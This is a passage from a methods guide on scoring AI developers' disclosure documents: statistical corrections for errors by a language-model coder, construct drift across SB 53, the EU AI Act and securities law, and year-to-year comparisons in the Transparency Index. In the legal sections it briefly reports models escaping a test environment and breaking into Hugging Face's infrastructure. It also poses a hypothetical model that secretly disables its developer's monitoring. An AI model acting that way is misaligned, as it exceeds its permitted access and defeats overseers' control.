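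### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen formula

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real disclosures that the coder credits. Specificity is the share of nondisclosures that the coder correctly codes as zero. A scorer estimates both by comparing a random sample of codes with reference codes. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, the model had a sensitivity of 56.6% and a specificity of 97.3%. It coded 90.6% of passages correctly overall, even though it missed more than 40% of the operational ones.

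In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that uses these two rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a test can come back positive:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

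true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model codes 100 fields for two invented companies, Alder and Birch, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85.

| | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields truly disclosed | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Real disclosures credited | 27 | 72 | |
| Fields credited by mistake | 10.5 | 3 | |
| Apparent score | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
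| Corrected score | 30 | 80 | 50 |

Alder's corrected score is (0.375 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30. Birch's is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The errors shrink every gap between companies' scores to 75% of its true size, a factor called Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A company that discloses 60 fields gets the right score on average, while companies that disclose fewer score too high and companies that disclose more score too low. If the model makes errors at the same rates for every company, the order stays the same, so a scorer who only wants a ranking doesn't need the correction.

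The formula can also return impossible values. With a specificity of 0.85, any company with an apparent score below 15 gets a negative corrected score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, replaces negative results with zero. A scorer who does the same should report it, because a negative result can mean that the error rates were measured on documents unlike the ones being scored.

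### When error rates differ between companies

It isn't safe to assume that a model's error rate is the same for every company's documents. A model may score English documents more accurately than Chinese ones, or system cards more accurately than legal filings, and a longer document has more passages that it could credit by mistake. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the search agent's misses on how companies built their models were concentrated at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

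In the next example, the model codes Cedar's English documents with the same error rates as before. Elm publishes in another language, where the model's sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.90.

| | Cedar | Elm | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields truly disclosed | 50 | 60 | Elm by 10 |
| Apparent score | 52.5 | 46 | Cedar by 6.5 |
| Corrected with Cedar's error rates | 50 | 41.3 | Cedar by 8.7 |
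| Each corrected with its own rates | 50 | 60 | Elm by 10 |

Applying a single correction to all the apparent scores widens the gaps between them by the same factor, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. Here it makes the false lead larger, and readers may trust that lead more because the scores have been "corrected".

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real data in which correction made the estimate worse. Mistral Large judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected judgments put it 12.7 points behind, and a single Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval, 19 to 49 points behind). The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right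 answers from its wrong ones.

Correcting each model separately with the same formula removed the false lead, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead because dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies any sampling error by about 11. With a judge that poor, it is sensible to have people do the coding.

A single correction can mislead even when the rates look similar. On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models and their true accuracy was nearly equal, but the single correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, with intervals, and weakening the claim when they are low or unequal.

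Estimating a separate correction for each group requires reference codes from every group. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) divided 1,000 randomly chosen, hand-coded tweets by political camp and estimated a correction within each. A project scoring AI disclosure documents could estimate corrections by language or document type in the same way.

### Drawing the reference sample

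A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare disclosure. If 10% of 200 sampled codes concern real disclosures, the scorer has only 20 cases to estimate sensitivity from. A model that finds 18 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

It helps to use stratified sampling, in which the scorer divides the codes into groups, such as the model's positive codes and its zeros, and samples each group at a chosen rate. The scorer must then weight each sampled code by one divided by its chance of selection, as in the human check of *ES-Trace*.

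Suppose a model returns 100 positive codes and 900 zeros. A reviewer checks all the positives and finds 90 correct, then checks 100 random zeros and finds four missed disclosures. Without weights, sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 94, or 96%. But each checked zero represents nine of the model's zeros, so the model probably missed about 36 disclosures, and sensitivity is 90 out of 126, or 71%. This estimate depends on just four missed disclosures, so the plausible range is about 50% to 87%, and only checking more zeros can narrow it.

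Specificity must also be estimated from enough cases. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which an earlier study based on only 32 uninfected women. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the mix of cases in the reference sample as coding proceeds, to get a narrower confidence interval for the same amount of work.

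Codes from one document also tend to share errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single judgments. Scorers can resample whole companies in the same way.

### Prediction-powered inference

A scorer can also correct an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract the model's average error in the reference sample from its average over all the other documents:

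corrected average = average model code − average of (model code − human code)

In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, the model's share was 11.60% and its average error was −4.93 points, so prediction-powered inference gives a corrected share of 11.60 + 4.93 = 16.53%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same answer here, but prediction-powered inference also works for scores from 0 to 5, which have no single sensitivity and specificity.

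The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model codes / N), where n is the number of documents in the reference sample and N is the number coded only by the model. Because N is usually large, the margin depends mostly on n and on how variable the errors are.

The table shows the results of applying several methods to 10,000 model codes and a random sample of 200 reference codes. The true share is 30%, and the model has the same error rates as in the Alder example.

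| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model codes alone | 37.5% | ±0.9 points |
| The 200 human codes alone | 30% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 30% | ±4.5 points |

The model codes alone have by far the smallest margin of error, but their interval misses the true value. Rogan–Gladen is no more precise here than ignoring the model, because dividing by 0.75 magnifies the sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that a scorer can use error rates from an earlier study, though those rates may no longer apply.

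Basic prediction-powered inference can be less precise than using human codes alone if the model is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's codes less weight when they are less informative. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that scorers may also gain precision by saving the model's probability for each possible code, not just the most likely code.

### Design-based supervised learning

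Scorers often want to explain why documents receive different codes as well as count the codes, for example by testing whether larger companies disclose more. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

The researcher first chooses documents for hand coding, with a known chance of selection for each one. A statistical model then learns to predict the human code from the language model's code and other facts, such as document type. Each prediction comes from a version trained on other documents. For hand-coded documents, the method adds a correction:

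corrected code = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) / chance of selection

The other documents keep their predicted codes, and the researcher then uses all the codes in an ordinary regression. If every document is equally likely to be selected and the prediction is the language model's code, the average of the corrected codes is the prediction-powered estimate.

The guarantee comes from the sampling, so it holds even if the language model is badly biased. Every document must have some chance of selection, which rules out checking only the easy ones. Next year's documents had no chance of selection this year, so they need a new sample.

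Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 data sets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. Without correction, its estimate of the prevalence of misinformation was off by 9 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. After correction with 100 human codes, the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone.

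A regression may need more than 100 reference codes. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on regressions in four data sets and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one data set it did worse than the expert codes alone, and the researchers could not identify why. Running both methods is worthwhile because a large difference between their results is a warning.

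### Wrong conclusions from model-coded data

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected codes lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science studies, producing 13 million codes. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a code was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared the results with those from human codes.

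The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures average two error rates. For GPT-4o, 26% of the tests found a significant difference where the human codes showed none, and 36% missed or reversed a difference that the human codes did show. Even accurate models, with F1 scores above 0.93, led to wrong conclusions more than half the time in several tasks. High agreement between human coders did not predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions.

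Researchers could also get almost any result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. In 94% of cases where the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. The newest models in the study are now well over a year old, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a scorer can still try several prompts and keep the one that gives the ranking they prefer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested a safeguard in which researchers commit to an analysis before the model that will do the coding exists. Of seven setups that had produced false results with an earlier model, six did not produce them with the next one.

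Correction reduced false findings in Baumann and colleagues' tests but caused researchers to miss more real differences. On average, using 1,000 human codes and no model codes worked best, with a risk of about 20%. That result may not apply to large collections, because in some tasks the human codes could make up as much as 70% of the data, leaving little for a model to add. For a ranking of a dozen companies, though, coding everything by hand may well be better than correcting a model's codes.

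### Errors in the reference codes

All these methods treat the reference codes as correct. If the coders who supply those codes give credit for any "external testing", the correction will move the model's results toward that loose reading, even if the field is supposed to cover only testing before release.

Jaworski and Sutton validated their classifier on 474 passages coded by one person, and reviewed only the cases in which that person and the classifier disagreed. Errors that both made were left uncorrected, so the classifier's measured accuracy is probably too high. The sample also contained no real reports of harm from AI, so the classifier's sensitivity for that field cannot be calculated from this sample. All 40 passages that it tagged as harm were false positives.

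Errors that people and models share are harder to detect. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) examines ratings of mathematics teaching, a task on which trained experts often disagree. Some models appeared to outperform people on standard measures, but closer analysis found spurious correlations and racial bias in the ratings of both. The items that a second pair of coders rechecks in the reference sample should therefore include some on which the model and the first coders agreed.

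### Scores for individual companies

A correction that works well on average can still be far off for one company. Even if the model's errors were independent and the scorer knew their rates exactly, Alder's corrected score would usually fall between about 21 and 39, because the number of mistakes in 100 fields varies by chance. Design-based supervised learning is even less suitable for single cases, because its corrected codes make sense only as part of an average. If a document had a 1% chance of selection and the method predicted 0 where the human coder found a disclosure, its corrected code would be 100 on a scale from 0 to 1.

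The formulas also do not identify which codes are wrong, so if a company disputes a code, someone has to reread the document. If there is no time to check every field, the reviewer can use the apparent score to decide which codes to check first. Alder has about 10 false credits and three missed disclosures, so the reviewer should start with its positive codes. Birch has about three false credits and eight missed disclosures, so the reviewer should start with its 25 zeros, which include all the missed disclosures.

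## Comparing documents written under different laws

Accurate codes can still mislead readers if a field keeps the same name but measures different things in different documents. This problem, called construct drift, is a particular risk when developers write under different laws, because each law has its own definitions and developers write to satisfy the law that applies to them.

### Where the laws differ

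Two laws can use similar terms for different things. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. Lost equity value does not count as damage. In a securities filing such as an S-1, however, a company describes risks largely because they could reduce the value of its shares. A field called "describes catastrophic risk" would therefore measure different things in a Californian safety framework and in an S-1.

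Even within SB 53, the term "critical safety incident" has two definitions. In the incident-reporting part, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the part that protects whistleblowers, it also counts if it results in property damage.

The laws also set different compute thresholds. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act's incident rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have to report serious incidents in the EU but not in California.

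The laws also differ in who receives the information.

| Law or code | Who it covers | What the public gets | What goes to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | A summary of training content | Serious incident reports, and technical documentation on request |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks and model reports |
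| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | A report on each new model and, from the larger companies, a safety framework | Incident reports and, from the larger companies, summaries of risks from internal use |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Documentation of training data | Nothing |
| US securities law | Companies that sell stock to the public | Filings with information material to investors | The same filings |

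All of these were in force in December 2026. The two Californian laws took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that led to the requests.

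The number of definitions is growing. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". A codebook should therefore record the date of each legal text it relies on.

### "Serious incident reported" under three laws

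A field called "serious incident reported" would mean different things under different laws, which makes it harder to code than many people would expect. The next table shows what it would mean under three sets of rules.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Any event that a reasonable investor would consider important |
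| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Companies with reporting duties to the SEC |
| To whom, and when | The AI Office, without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Investors, in a public filing |
| Whether the public sees it | Only if someone chooses to publish it | No, but anonymous totals begin in 2027 | Yes |
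| What a blank in public text means | No incident, a confidential report or a missed report | The same | No incident, one the company judged immaterial, or a missed report |

The same event can be judged reportable under one law but not under another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in the EU. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office and published an account of the hack.

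A coder working from public text would credit OpenAI under either law because it published the account. That code would correctly record public disclosure, but coders could not use it to judge whether OpenAI had met a legal duty, since California did not require a report.

Another incident shows how hard a blank can be to interpret. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have broken the law, or the law may not have required it to report the incident.

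### How confidential reports lower a score

Suppose four developers are subject to SB 53, and a scorer codes the field from public text alone.

| Developer | What happened | Legal position | Public-text code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | A critical incident, which it reported confidentially within 15 days | Complied | 0 |
| Hazel | A similar incident, which it reported to nobody | Broke the law | 0 |
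| Maple | A minor incident, which it described in a blog post | Had no duty to report | 1 |
| Rowan | No incident | Had no duty to report | 0 |

Fir and Hazel both score zero, although Fir followed the law and Hazel broke it. Maple gets the only point, although its incident was minor and the law required nothing. Fir's zero is correct if the score is meant to measure what the public can learn about incidents. But if readers use the score to judge whether developers report incidents to the authorities, the zero penalizes Fir for using the channel the law created.

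More searching would not uncover incidents that were reported only to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If a future report counted five incidents and developers had publicly described only two of them, a scorer would know that three were missing from public documents but not which companies they involved.

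A scorer can ask developers whether they have filed a report, but a developer may refuse to answer, and outsiders cannot check a "yes". For a field about reporting to regulators, the coder should record "cannot tell" for Fir, Hazel and Rowan and leave the field out of their totals, as with other missing codes.

### What happened when a scholar recoded an index of laws

Scores that compare laws across countries can contain large errors. In 1998, the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny published the Antidirector Rights Index, which scored 49 countries on six rules that protect shareholders. More than 100 articles have used it. In *‘Law and Finance’ Revisited*, Spamann (2008) recoded 46 of the countries with the help of local lawyers, which changed the scores of 33 of them (72%). The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53. The published version,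 *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann, 2010), gives the same figures.

Many of the original codes were defensible for one country but inconsistent with the code for another. For example, cumulative voting helps minority shareholders elect directors. Finland and the United States both let companies adopt it but did not make it the default, yet Finland got a 0 and the United States a 1. Austria and Germany had almost identical rules on offering new shares to existing shareholders first, but Austria got a 1 and Germany a 0. The definitions did not specify whether a rule had to be mandatory or whether a default or an option was enough.

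Errors were much more common on some fields than on others. One field depended on the percentage of shares that investors need to call a special meeting, which a coder can look up. The correlation between its original and corrected codes was 0.98. For the field on protecting oppressed minorities, the correlation was 0.22. Spamann found that 44 of the 46 countries gave shareholders the rights described in the field's definition, but only 24 received credit in the original index.

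The corrections overturned well-known findings. In the original index, common-law countries scored higher on shareholder protection than civil-law countries, but this difference disappeared after the corrections. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

Spamann also had to interpret the vague definitions, and chose the readings that seemed most sensible. Those readings gave the highest correlation with the original index, so other plausible readings would have made the original look worse. A reading that kept the United States at 5 lowered the correlation to 0.28.

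Three of the original economists later revised the index with Simeon Djankov. Their version had a correlation of 0.67 with Spamann's, mainly because they had changed what some fields measured. In one field, a country lost the point if its law explicitly let companies block shareholders from selling before a meeting, but kept it if the law allowed this only by implication. Spamann objects that this counts wording instead of legal rules. A coder who searches a safety framework for the exact terms of SB 53 would make a similar mistake.

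The original index's 72% error rate does not necessarily apply to an AI scoring project. The index relied mostly on secondary sources, involved no lawyers in collecting the data, and compared far more legal systems than a careful project would. Still, it shows that a short list of plausible yes-or-no questions can produce many errors when applied across countries, and that researchers can build on the results for a decade before anyone checks most of the codes.

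### Making the codes comparable

A crosswalk is a table that matches requirements from different laws by what they accomplish, even if the laws use different names for them. For incidents, one function might be telling an authority about harm the model caused, and another might be giving the public an account of that harm. The scorer enters the clause from each law that serves each function, and leaves the cell empty if there is none. AB 2013 would leave both of these cells empty because it concerns only training data.

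*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* offers a starting point for comparing training-data disclosures under different laws. It lists information about personal data under both AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, consent under the EU's data protection law, and details about data workers under none of the three. However, the list puts copyrighted content under AB 2013 alone, although the paper's introduction describes the EU's training-data summary as covering copyright too. The researchers present the list as an inventory, not a deep legal analysis, so a scorer should check each entry against the law and any official template.

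A crosswalk can also hide differences between provisions. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a model, and a developer could comply by stating that none were. The EU Code commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Both provisions belong in a row called "outside evaluation", even though the SB 53 provision requires only disclosure.

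For each incident, the coder can record separately whether the law required a report, whether the developer told a regulator, and whether it told the public. For the Hugging Face hack, the answer to the first question is "no" under SB 53 and "yes, according to legal commentators" under the EU AI Act. For RubyGems, it is "unclear". Because courts have yet to settle many of these questions, the coder should name whoever made the legal judgment and should be allowed to enter "unclear" rather than guess.

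Each coder should code documents from several regimes, so that one person's strictness is not mistaken for a difference between laws. A local lawyer can explain each regime's rules, and one person can then check that the codes are consistent. Spamann combined local lawyers with central checks and a 15-page coding protocol, but had to drop three countries because no suitable lawyer replied.

Lawyers should answer before they see any existing codes. In an earlier survey, other researchers showed local experts the original codes for their own countries, and the experts reported only eight errors in total. Spamann suspects that the experts interpreted the vague definitions in whatever way made the original codes correct.

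**Shared test passages.** Coders for every regime can also code the same invented passages, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues used a related method for a different index of shareholder protection. They asked law firms about the rules governing one transaction, in which a company insider stands to profit at other shareholders' expense, and compared the answers across 72 countries. The table below applies the same approach to incidents and gives the likely answer to "Would the developer have to report this?"

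| Test passage | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under test break into another company's servers and cause $2 million of damage. Nobody is hurt. | Arguable | No | Only if material |
| Thieves copy a model's weights. Nobody is hurt. | Yes under the Code, less clear under the Act | No | Probably |
| During ordinary use inside the company, a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No harm follows. | Probably not | Yes | Only if material |
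| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice, and one user dies. | Yes | No | Only if material |

SB 53 and the EU rules probably differ on at least three of the four passages, and neither is always stricter, so a scorer can't make the scores comparable by subtracting a few points from companies under one regime.

The same passages can test whether coders apply the same standard if the scorer replaces the legal question with a factual one, such as "Did the model cause harm outside the company?" All the coders should then agree, whichever law they know best. If those who handle European documents say "yes" more often, they are probably applying a looser standard. Coders who do well on short, clear passages may still code a 200-page system card poorly, so they also need to code some of the same real documents.

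A field works the same way across groups if developers with similar scores on the other fields are equally likely to earn its point, whichever law applies to them. When a test question fails this statistical check, psychologists call the problem differential item functioning.

Suppose 30 developers, 15 under each of two laws, have similar scores on every field other than incident reporting. Under the first law, 12 earn the point for reporting incidents, and under the second, 5 do. The odds of earning the point are 12 to 3 under the first law and 5 to 10 under the second, so they are eight times as high under the first. The scorer should then reread the field and the documents.

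The check cannot show whether a difference arises because coders apply the field differently or because developers under the first law really disclose more. It also misses drift that affects every field, because the scorer uses the other fields to decide which developers are similar. The biggest practical problem is that most rankings cover about a dozen companies, so even a large difference on one field could easily be due to chance. Until there are many more documents to compare, scorers will learn more from reading the laws and using test passages than from this check.

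### Code signatories in the Transparency Index

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. The scores do not support the conclusion that the Code made the signatories more transparent.

The figure depends on how the scorer classifies xAI, which signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. The other signatories among the 13 companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. The next table shows the gap recalculated from the companies' published totals, with the number of companies in brackets.

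| Comparison | Signatories | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, with xAI as a signatory | 45.0 (8) | 33.8 (5) | 11.2 |
| xAI counted as a nonsignatory | 49.4 (7) | 30.5 (6) | 18.9 |
| IBM left out, with xAI as a signatory | 37.9 (7) | 33.8 (5) | 4.1 |
| Only companies that wrote their own reports | 56.4 (5) | 48.5 (2) | 7.9 |
| Only companies whose reports the Index team wrote | 26.0 (3) | 24.0 (3) | 2.0 |

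Moving one company from one group to the other increases the score gap between signatories and other companies by more than two-thirds, and removing IBM, which scored 95, cuts it by almost two-thirds. The gap also shrinks when we compare only companies whose reports had the same kind of author. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own reports, compared with two of the five other companies, and companies that wrote their own generally scored about twice as high.

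Chance could also produce a gap of this size. If someone picked eight of the 13 companies at random and compared them with the other five, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

The timing makes it even less likely that the Code had an effect, because the EU published it in July 2025 and the Index team had finalized its scores before October. Companies that were already open may also have found it easier to sign. Wan and colleagues call the signatories' lead slight and attribute most of it to fields about how a model is distributed and used, such as usage policies.

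The Code may still have affected what companies disclose. Much of the information it requires goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on a model, so a large increase in disclosure could fail to show up in the Index. To measure an effect on public disclosure, researchers would need to code the same fields for signatories and other companies, before the Code and well after it. They would also have to rule out other reasons why the two groups changed differently.

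### A model card marked as violating a later law

Errors in coding documents across laws can also enter the data that people use to train and test AI models. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Grok 4.1 to search the web for cases related to 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies. The dataset has 106,009 cases, including 1,501 for SB 53. One example in the paper concerns Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023. The record describes Mixtral's model card as containing little about safety testing and labels its relation to an SB 53 rule "VIOLATES".

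The label is wrong as a statement about the law, for several reasons:

- The "rule" comes from the legislature's findings, which explain why it passed the law. This finding says that not all developers report enough and that mandatory reporting is necessary. It does not itself require anyone to do anything.
- SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about two years after Mistral released the model.
- Mixtral was almost certainly far below the law's computing threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, and Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters at a time. Reaching 10^26 operations would have taken more than 1,000 trillion tokens, hundreds of times what developers typically used then.

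The record includes no investigation or penalty, and the only entry in its list of applicable rules is "Model card technical reporting standards". The record may fairly describe a sparse model card, but it is not evidence that Mistral broke a law.

The search prompt probably contributed to the error. Its instructions were to find 8 to 10 real examples per rule, or "closely analogous" ones if there were no exact matches. SB 53 was so new that exact matches must have been scarce, yet the dataset has about nine cases for each SB 53 rule. The prompt also had only two labels, "VIOLATES" and "COMPLIES", with no option for a rule that did not apply.

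At least two of the other five printed examples also apply a rule to events that predate it. One marks a border surveillance project that ran from 2017 to 2020 as complying with the EU AI Act, which dates from 2024. Another applies a 2024 money laundering directive to a bank's conduct between 2010 and 2016. Six examples chosen for a paper can't show how common the problem is among 106,009 cases, but they are reason enough to check dates before using the data.

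To check their data, Hu and colleagues had three PhD students rate how relevant the rule was to the case in 2,220 examples, and the average score was about 92%. But a rule can be highly relevant to a case that did not violate it, so the ratings did not test whether each case was a violation. The paper uses the cases to test whether language models can tell permitted from prohibited conduct, so a model that correctly found no violation in the Mixtral case could be marked wrong.

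In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group argued that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

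Only California's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. Unless a court finds a violation, a coder can record the Midas Project's allegation, OpenAI's denial, and the disputed passage of the framework.

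## Comparing scores across years and revised documents

A developer's score can change from one year to the next because the developer discloses more or less, the coder reads a different text, or the scorer has changed the codebook. An average score can also change because the scorer includes different companies. Readers tend to assume that a change in score reflects a change in how much the developer discloses.

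It is hard to tell whether a score rose because a company disclosed more or because the scorers judged the same information differently. In 2023 and 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 fields and scored three companies on the same model both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60, and OpenAI from 48 to 49. The text had changed because companies wrote their own reports in 2024. According to Wan and colleagues, roughly half of AI21's points in 2024 came from information it first published in its report, so much of its rise came from new disclosure. The other dozen or so points of the rise must have come from information that the team had missed or not credited in 2023, or that AI21 had published in the meantime.

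### The Index's fall from 58 to 41

The Index's average score fell from 57.93 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) announced the fall "with this change in criteria in mind", but the set of companies scored had also changed. Nine companies appear in both editions, so their totals can help separate the effect of that change from changes in the same companies' scores.

| Companies averaged | Average score | Change from previous row |
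|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The change in which companies were scored accounts for 11.1 of the 17.2 points, or almost two-thirds. The five companies that left after 2024 averaged 62.6, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

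Wan and colleagues list six score decreases in a footnote, averaging 15.5 points. That figure greatly overstates the average fall among companies scored in both years, because the list includes only companies that fell. It also leaves out AI21, which fell by 9 points, as well as the two companies that rose, IBM by 31 and Writer by 16.

Even the 6.1-point fall does not isolate a change in disclosure, because all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024 but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The other seven companies' scores fell by only 1.9 points on average, but individual changes ranged from −29 to +31, so the average is consistent with a substantial underlying fall or rise. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but the company had also replaced its open-weight flagship model with a closed one.

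The fields changed even more than the companies did. Only 9 of the 100 fields stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Nobody has measured the net effect of these changes on scores. Some made points harder to earn, such as the stricter rule on capabilities, while others made them easier, such as the credit for naming whoever holds missing information.

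Individual disclosures are easier to compare across years than total scores. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025, neither company disclosed the equivalent information about its new flagship model. Both omissions are losses of information, regardless of how the average score changed.

### Separating new fields from new behavior

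The direct way to separate the effect of changes in the codebook from changes in the disclosures is to score the old reports on the new fields and the new reports on the old fields. For the nine companies in both editions, two of the four averages needed already exist, because each edition scored its own reports on its own fields.

| | 2024 fields | 2025 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 reports | 55.3 | Not scored |
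| 2025 reports | Not scored | 49.2 |

If the 2024 reports averaged 45 on the 2025 fields, the new fields would be harder than the old ones, and the companies would have improved by about 4 points. If the 2024 reports averaged 60, the companies' transparency would have fallen by about 11 points.

Companies wrote each report to answer that year's questions. A company had little reason to list the agent protocols its model supported in a 2024 report, even if it had published them elsewhere, because the Index first included that question in 2025. Scoring old reports on new fields therefore tends to understate past transparency, and scoring new reports on old fields tends to understate current transparency. A scorer who does both gets two estimates of the change between years, with opposite biases. Searching archived copies of the companies' websites would reduce both biases, but it takes longer.

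The same coders should score both sets of documents in mixed order, so that a change in the coders' strictness does not look like a change in disclosure.

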